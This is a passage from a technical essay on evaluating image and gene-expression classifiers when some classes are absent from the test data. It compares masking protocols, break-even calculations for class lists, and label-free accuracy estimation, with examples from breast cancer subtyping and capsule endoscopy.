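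The African test can't show how often a list causes such errors. Fergus included only photographs of DeepFaune-SSA's classes and of a few close relatives, such as the vervet monkey, which he scored only at genus level. Field photographs would also include animals with no close relative on the model's list, and any species name it gave them would be wrong. SpeciesNet is more likely to have a class for such an animal, but its country filter could still rule out the right name. A filter is worthwhile if it corrects more errors than it causes. A field team could check this by saving the unfiltered scores and asking an expert to review a sample of the detections that the filter removed.

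## Which evaluation protocol fits which use

Unlike a location filter, most benchmark masks come from the test labels, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting accuracy is informative about use outside the benchmark. The disagreement is easier to settle once the purpose of the accuracy figure is clear, because a mask that suits a comparison of two models can give a misleading forecast of how either will perform in use.

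### The case for masking

Unmasked accuracy depends both on how well a classifier tells the present classes apart and on whether it scores the absent classes below them. One can improve while the other gets worse. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned models on Office-Home, the models became slightly better at telling the held-out classes apart, but their unmasked accuracy on those classes collapsed. A researcher who looked only at unmasked accuracy would have discarded features that had improved.

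A class can also be absent because the test set follows a different labelling standard. Without a mask, that difference looks like a weakness of the model. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier on gene activity in tumours from METABRIC, a group of patients with six subtype labels. They tested it on TCGA-BRCA, whose labels follow PAM50, a standard with five subtypes. The sixth, claudin-low, can never be correct there, but the classifier assigned it to 75 of the 987 patients. Masking it corrected 59 of those 75 answers and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7%.

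A user can often apply the same mask. A hospital that wants PAM50 labels knows which five they are and can remove the sixth. Unmasked accuracy then understates the accuracy a competent user would get.

The best argument against masking absent classes is that recognising an object includes scoring its class above them. Masking corrects the answer for the earlier lighthouse drawing, but the model still responds weakly to the true class. This argument is weaker for the fine-tuned models, because their scores for the held-out classes had only dropped as a group.

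### The case against masks from test labels

The more serious objection is that the mask may come from the test labels, which reveal exactly which classes occur but aren't available to a user. Liu and colleagues took their mask from the PAM50 standard and warn that reading it off the target labels "would leak the labels and inflate the result".

In TCGA-BRCA both routes give the same mask, since all five subtypes occur there. They could differ in a small hospital. The Normal-like subtype makes up 3.6% of TCGA-BRCA patients, so a random group of 30 such patients would include none about a third of the time. A mask built from the labels would then remove Normal-like too, although the hospital had no reason to rule it out.

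A mask built from the labels reveals much more information when the class list is long. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers users who define a large panel of classes when only some are present in the data, for example in a batch of patches from one satellite image. Its tests range from batches with one to four classes to batches with all of them. Suppose a user lists 100 classes and a batch contains three. The user's own mask leaves 100 candidates, while a mask from the labels leaves three and raises the accuracy of random guessing from 1% to 33%.

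Defenders can answer that a comparison stays fair if every model gets the same hint. But the hint doesn't help every model equally. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on 694 of the TCGA-BRCA patients:

| Classifier | Six candidates | Five candidates | Gain from the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.3% | 80.5% | 7.2 points |
| Random forest | 75.4% | 78.8% | 3.5 points |
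| XGBoost | 72.0% | 78.0% | 5.9 points |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, beats logistic regression by 14 patients without the mask and loses to it by 12 with the mask. Both leads are small enough that chance could explain either one. Still, the mask helps logistic regression twice as much as it helps the random forest, and a reader would pick a different model depending on the protocol.

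Masking out the classes absent from the test labels is a valid way to measure how well a model separates the remaining classes. Presenting the result as the accuracy to expect in use is misleading unless users can get the same list of classes from another source.

### Six protocols side by side

Testers have more options than masking or not masking:

| Protocol | Assumes | Measures | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
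| Mask from test labels | The tester may use the labels to choose the candidates | How well the model separates the present classes | Errors that absent classes cause, and whether a user could obtain the mask |
| Full label space | The user has no information about which classes occur | Accuracy of the model as supplied | Whether present or absent classes cause the errors |
| Mask from information available in use | A checklist, labelling standard or similar source exists | Accuracy of the model and the list together | Errors on unlisted classes, if the test leaves them out |
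| Mask estimated from unlabelled target data | Predictions reveal which classes are missing | Accuracy of the model and the estimator together | Present classes that the estimator removed, if the tester reports only the average |
| Growing sets of distractor classes | The added names resemble those a user would add | How accuracy falls as the list grows | The loss at full length, if the tester reports only an average over lengths |
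| Full label space with rejection of unknown classes | The unknown test images resemble those in use | Correct labels and correct refusals | The balance between the two, if one score combines them |

Masking classes using the test labels and masking them using available information can give identical accuracy, as they would in TCGA-BRCA. But the two methods differ in whether a user can expect the same accuracy on the next group of patients.

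### Comparing representations

A researcher who wants to know which network has learned better features should use masking to restrict every model's predictions to the same fixed list of classes. This matters most when the datasets have different labels, because without a shared list the models would be performing different tasks.

Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, faced this problem with images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. They fine-tuned 11 pre-trained networks on the Norwegian dataset Kvasir-Capsule and tested them on two others, CV2024 and Galar. The three datasets share only eight classes, such as ulcers and bleeding. For comparisons between datasets, Hanson and Jha dropped all images of other classes and masked the corresponding outputs. They separately reported results for each dataset's own, longer list of classes.

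On Kvasir-Capsule the mask hardly affected the ranking of the networks. The rank correlation between the 11-class and the 8-class results was 0.955, where 1 would mean identical order. The choice of target dataset mattered far more:

| Network | Rank on Kvasir-Capsule | Rank on CV2024 | Rank on Galar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B/384 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

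The mask restricts all three columns to the same eight classes, so a different list of candidates cannot explain these changes. The 0.955 is weaker support for masking in general, because it comes from source images and from removing only three classes. In the breast cancer data, removing a single class reversed the ranking of two models on the target.

Hanson and Jha also point out that a masked classifier differs from one trained on eight classes, since the other classes may have influenced what it learned. The difference may sometimes be small. They cite the ImageNet-A work of Hendrycks and colleagues, where a 1,000-class network restricted to 200 outputs was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as one fine-tuned on those 200 classes. That result may not hold for drawings.

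A researcher comparing representations should still compute unmasked accuracy and tell readers if it changes the ranking of the models.

### Deployment with a known class list

A user who has a list of the classes expected to be present should test the model with the version of that list that will be available when the system runs. The test images must include everything that turns up, whether or not it is on the list. If the tester discards images of unlisted classes, the test will miss the errors that the list causes.

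Take a classifier with these invented accuracies. Without a list it gets 60% of images right, whatever they show. With the list it gets 72% right on listed classes and none on the rest, because the mask has removed the correct answer. Out of 1,000 images:

| Share of unlisted images | Right with the list | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 691 | 600 |
| 16.7% | 600 | 600 |
| 25% | 540 | 600 |

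At 4%, the list corrects about 115 images of listed classes and spoils 24 of unlisted ones. To find the break-even point, let u be the share of unlisted images and set the two accuracies equal:

$$0.72\,(1-u) = 0.60 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u = 1 - \frac{0.60}{0.72} = \frac{1}{6}$$

One sixth is generous, and a careless list could still pass. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and it assumes that the model recognises unlisted classes as well as listed ones. Let g be the gain from the list on listed classes, a the unmasked accuracy on unlisted ones, and k the cost of losing a correct answer on an unlisted image relative to a listed one. The list breaks even when its gains equal its weighted losses:

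$$(1-u)\,g = u\,k\,a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u = \frac{g}{g + k\,a}$$

With g = 0.12, a = 0.60 and k = 1, the break-even share is again one sixth. If the model gets only 20% of unlisted images right, the list removes fewer correct answers and the break-even share rises to 37.5%. If the purpose is to catch an invasive species and each lost detection counts as ten ordinary errors, the break-even share with a = 0.60 falls to 2%, so the list that gained 91 correct answers at a share of 4% would do more harm than good.

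A small labelled sample can show whether the share of images from unlisted classes is above or below the break-even point. If 100 random images include none, the true share is probably below 3%. That is enough to decide when the break-even point is one sixth, but a break-even point of 2% would require about 150 images with none from an unlisted class. A user who is still unsure can lower the logits of unlisted classes by a constant instead of removing them, so that the classifier can still predict an unlisted class when the picture is very clear.

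### Deployment without a class list

If a user has no list of the classes present, accuracy on the full label space is the figure to plan with. The evidence is mixed on whether users can improve on that accuracy by inferring from the unlabelled images which classes are missing.

Liu and colleagues estimated class frequencies by the method of Saerens and colleagues, with and without the knowledge that claudin-low was impossible:

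| Treatment of the predictions | TCGA-BRCA | GSE21653 (266 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 63.2% |
| Mask only | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Estimated frequencies, no mask | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Mask and estimated frequencies | 80.7% | 74.1% |

Estimation without the mask helped in both groups, and in the smaller group it did as well as the mask alone. But it failed to identify claudin-low as absent from TCGA-BRCA, estimating its share at 7.5% of patients when the true share was zero. The method's only evidence was a few low-confidence claudin-low predictions, which look the same whether the subtype is impossible or merely rare.

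Liu and colleagues then built a detector that uses the predictions to flag absent classes. On simulated data, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points over no correction. Its worst result was on data with no absent classes, where it flagged classes that were present and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 71.2%. An estimated mask can therefore fail in the same way as an incomplete list, and test results should include the errors the mask causes.

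The gains that Han and colleagues report for CLIP are not evidence for estimated masks. Their printed correction formula divides each class's probability by its estimated frequency. Taken literally, this raises the scores of the classes that seem rarest, which is the opposite of what a mask does. The paper also describes no test with absent classes.

Some users have no fixed list because their classes keep changing. Ren and colleagues give new diseases and new products in an online shop as examples, and argue that tests with a fixed vocabulary overestimate how well CLIP handles such changes. Adding distractor names step by step shows how much accuracy on the old classes falls as the list grows. The distractors should be names the user could plausibly add, and the tester should report accuracy with the longest list as well as the average.

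This protocol still assumes that the right name is on the list. When a new product arrives before anyone has added its name, the model can only refuse to answer or get it wrong. Testing how it handles such products requires images of unknown classes and a rejection threshold fixed beforehand. A shop that runs CLIP may need both tests, one for before someone adds the new name and one for after.

### Estimating accuracy without target labels

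A user who cannot label target images can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but the estimate is especially unreliable when the target has few classes.

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence, where an image's confidence is its highest softmax probability. Networks tend to be overconfident, so most methods first adjust the estimate using labelled source images. Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold. If the model gets 80% of source images right, they choose the threshold that 80% of source images exceed. If 55% of target images exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 55%.

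Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested such methods on targets with most classes absent. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the commonest of the ten classes had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The test images came only from the two rarest classes, with 95 kinds of artificial distortion. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, first with one adjustment for all classes and then with a separate adjustment for each predicted class:

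| Method | One adjustment | Separate adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, unadjusted | 57.0 | – |
| Subtract the source overconfidence | 36.1 | 34.1 |
| Rescale the logits | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Threshold | 23.1 | 15.7 |
| Rescale, then threshold | 21.5 | 14.3 |

Li and colleagues also tried three other confidence scores in place of the highest probability. Over all 16 combinations of adjustment and score, the average error was 27.0 points with one adjustment and 21.7 with separate ones. In their main classification tests, where most targets contained every class, the averages were 6.6 and 5.8.

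Separate adjustments help only partly because they depend on the predicted class, not the true one. Suppose 80% of the source images that the classifier labels "castle" show castles. If the target contains no castles, every "castle" prediction is wrong, but the adjusted estimate still counts about 80% of them as correct.

The smallest error in the experiment, 8.6 points, came from an unadjusted score called energy, which combines all the logits. A user without labels would have had no reason to choose it. When Li and colleagues used the same score to estimate what share of the true heart tissue a network had found in scans, they were off by more than 60 points.

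These figures are close to a worst case, because the network had seen very few training images of the two classes that remained. In real data, the remaining classes can instead be the ones most common in training. Two of the seven skin-lesion collections that Li and colleagues used contain only moles and melanomas, which were the most common of the seven classes in training. Li and colleagues describe their method as fairly robust to changed class frequencies but most accurate when the frequencies match. For severe shifts, they recommend checking it on a small labelled sample.

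Methods that use the spread of predictions have a different weakness, sensitivity to class imbalance. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) estimates accuracy partly from how widely a model spreads its predictions over the classes. This works if the test classes are fairly balanced, but the estimate became inaccurate when the rarest class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. An absent class is an even more extreme imbalance. If only two classes are present, a model that labels every image correctly spreads its predictions no more widely than one that wrongly predicts only two classes.

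If the class list is reliable, any answer outside it is an error, so unmasked accuracy can be no higher than the share of answers inside it. For TCGA-BRCA this ceiling is 92.4%, far above the actual accuracy of 73.8%. If the user applies the mask, the adjustment on source images needs the same mask, because masking changes the probabilities and a threshold learned from unmasked scores may not suit masked ones.

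Labelling some images is usually better. If the true accuracy is 60%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled images is off by about 4 percentage points on average, which is much less than the error of any method in the table above.

### What a test should report

Since a single run gives both masked and unmasked accuracy, there is little excuse for publishing only one. The following minimum lets a reader work out which question a result answers. The breast cancer test serves as the example:

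| Item | Breast cancer test on TCGA-BRCA |
|---|---|
| Unmasked and masked accuracy | 73.8% and 79.7% |
| Matched-subset baseline under each | METABRIC patients with the five PAM50 subtypes, scored with six candidates and with five |
| Share of errors that fall in absent classes | 75 of 259, or 29% |
| Class list | Luminal A, Luminal B, HER2-enriched, Basal-like, Normal-like |
| Origin of the mask | The PAM50 standard, not the test labels |

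The baseline is the part most likely to go wrong. Of the 206 held-out METABRIC patients, 19 had claudin-low tumours, a subtype absent from the TCGA-BRCA group. The classifier's accuracy of 73.8% on both groups therefore does not show that it lost nothing in the move to TCGA-BRCA. Comparing the masked TCGA-BRCA score of 79.7% with the METABRIC score would be even more misleading, because the classifier would seem to do better on the new patients than on those from its own dataset. The proper baseline leaves out the 19 patients and scores the other 187 twice, once with all classes and once with the mask, so that the accuracy drop can be split as described earlier.

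The share of errors in which the classifier predicted an absent class is the most that a mask could correct. The masking gap does not measure this share, because 16 of the 75 claudin-low predictions were still wrong with the mask.

The class list should name the classes, not just count them, because readers can't tell from "five of six" whether the missing class is easily confused with the others. If the mask comes from a checklist or standard, the report should include its version and the share of test images it did not cover. Readers need that share for the break-even calculation.
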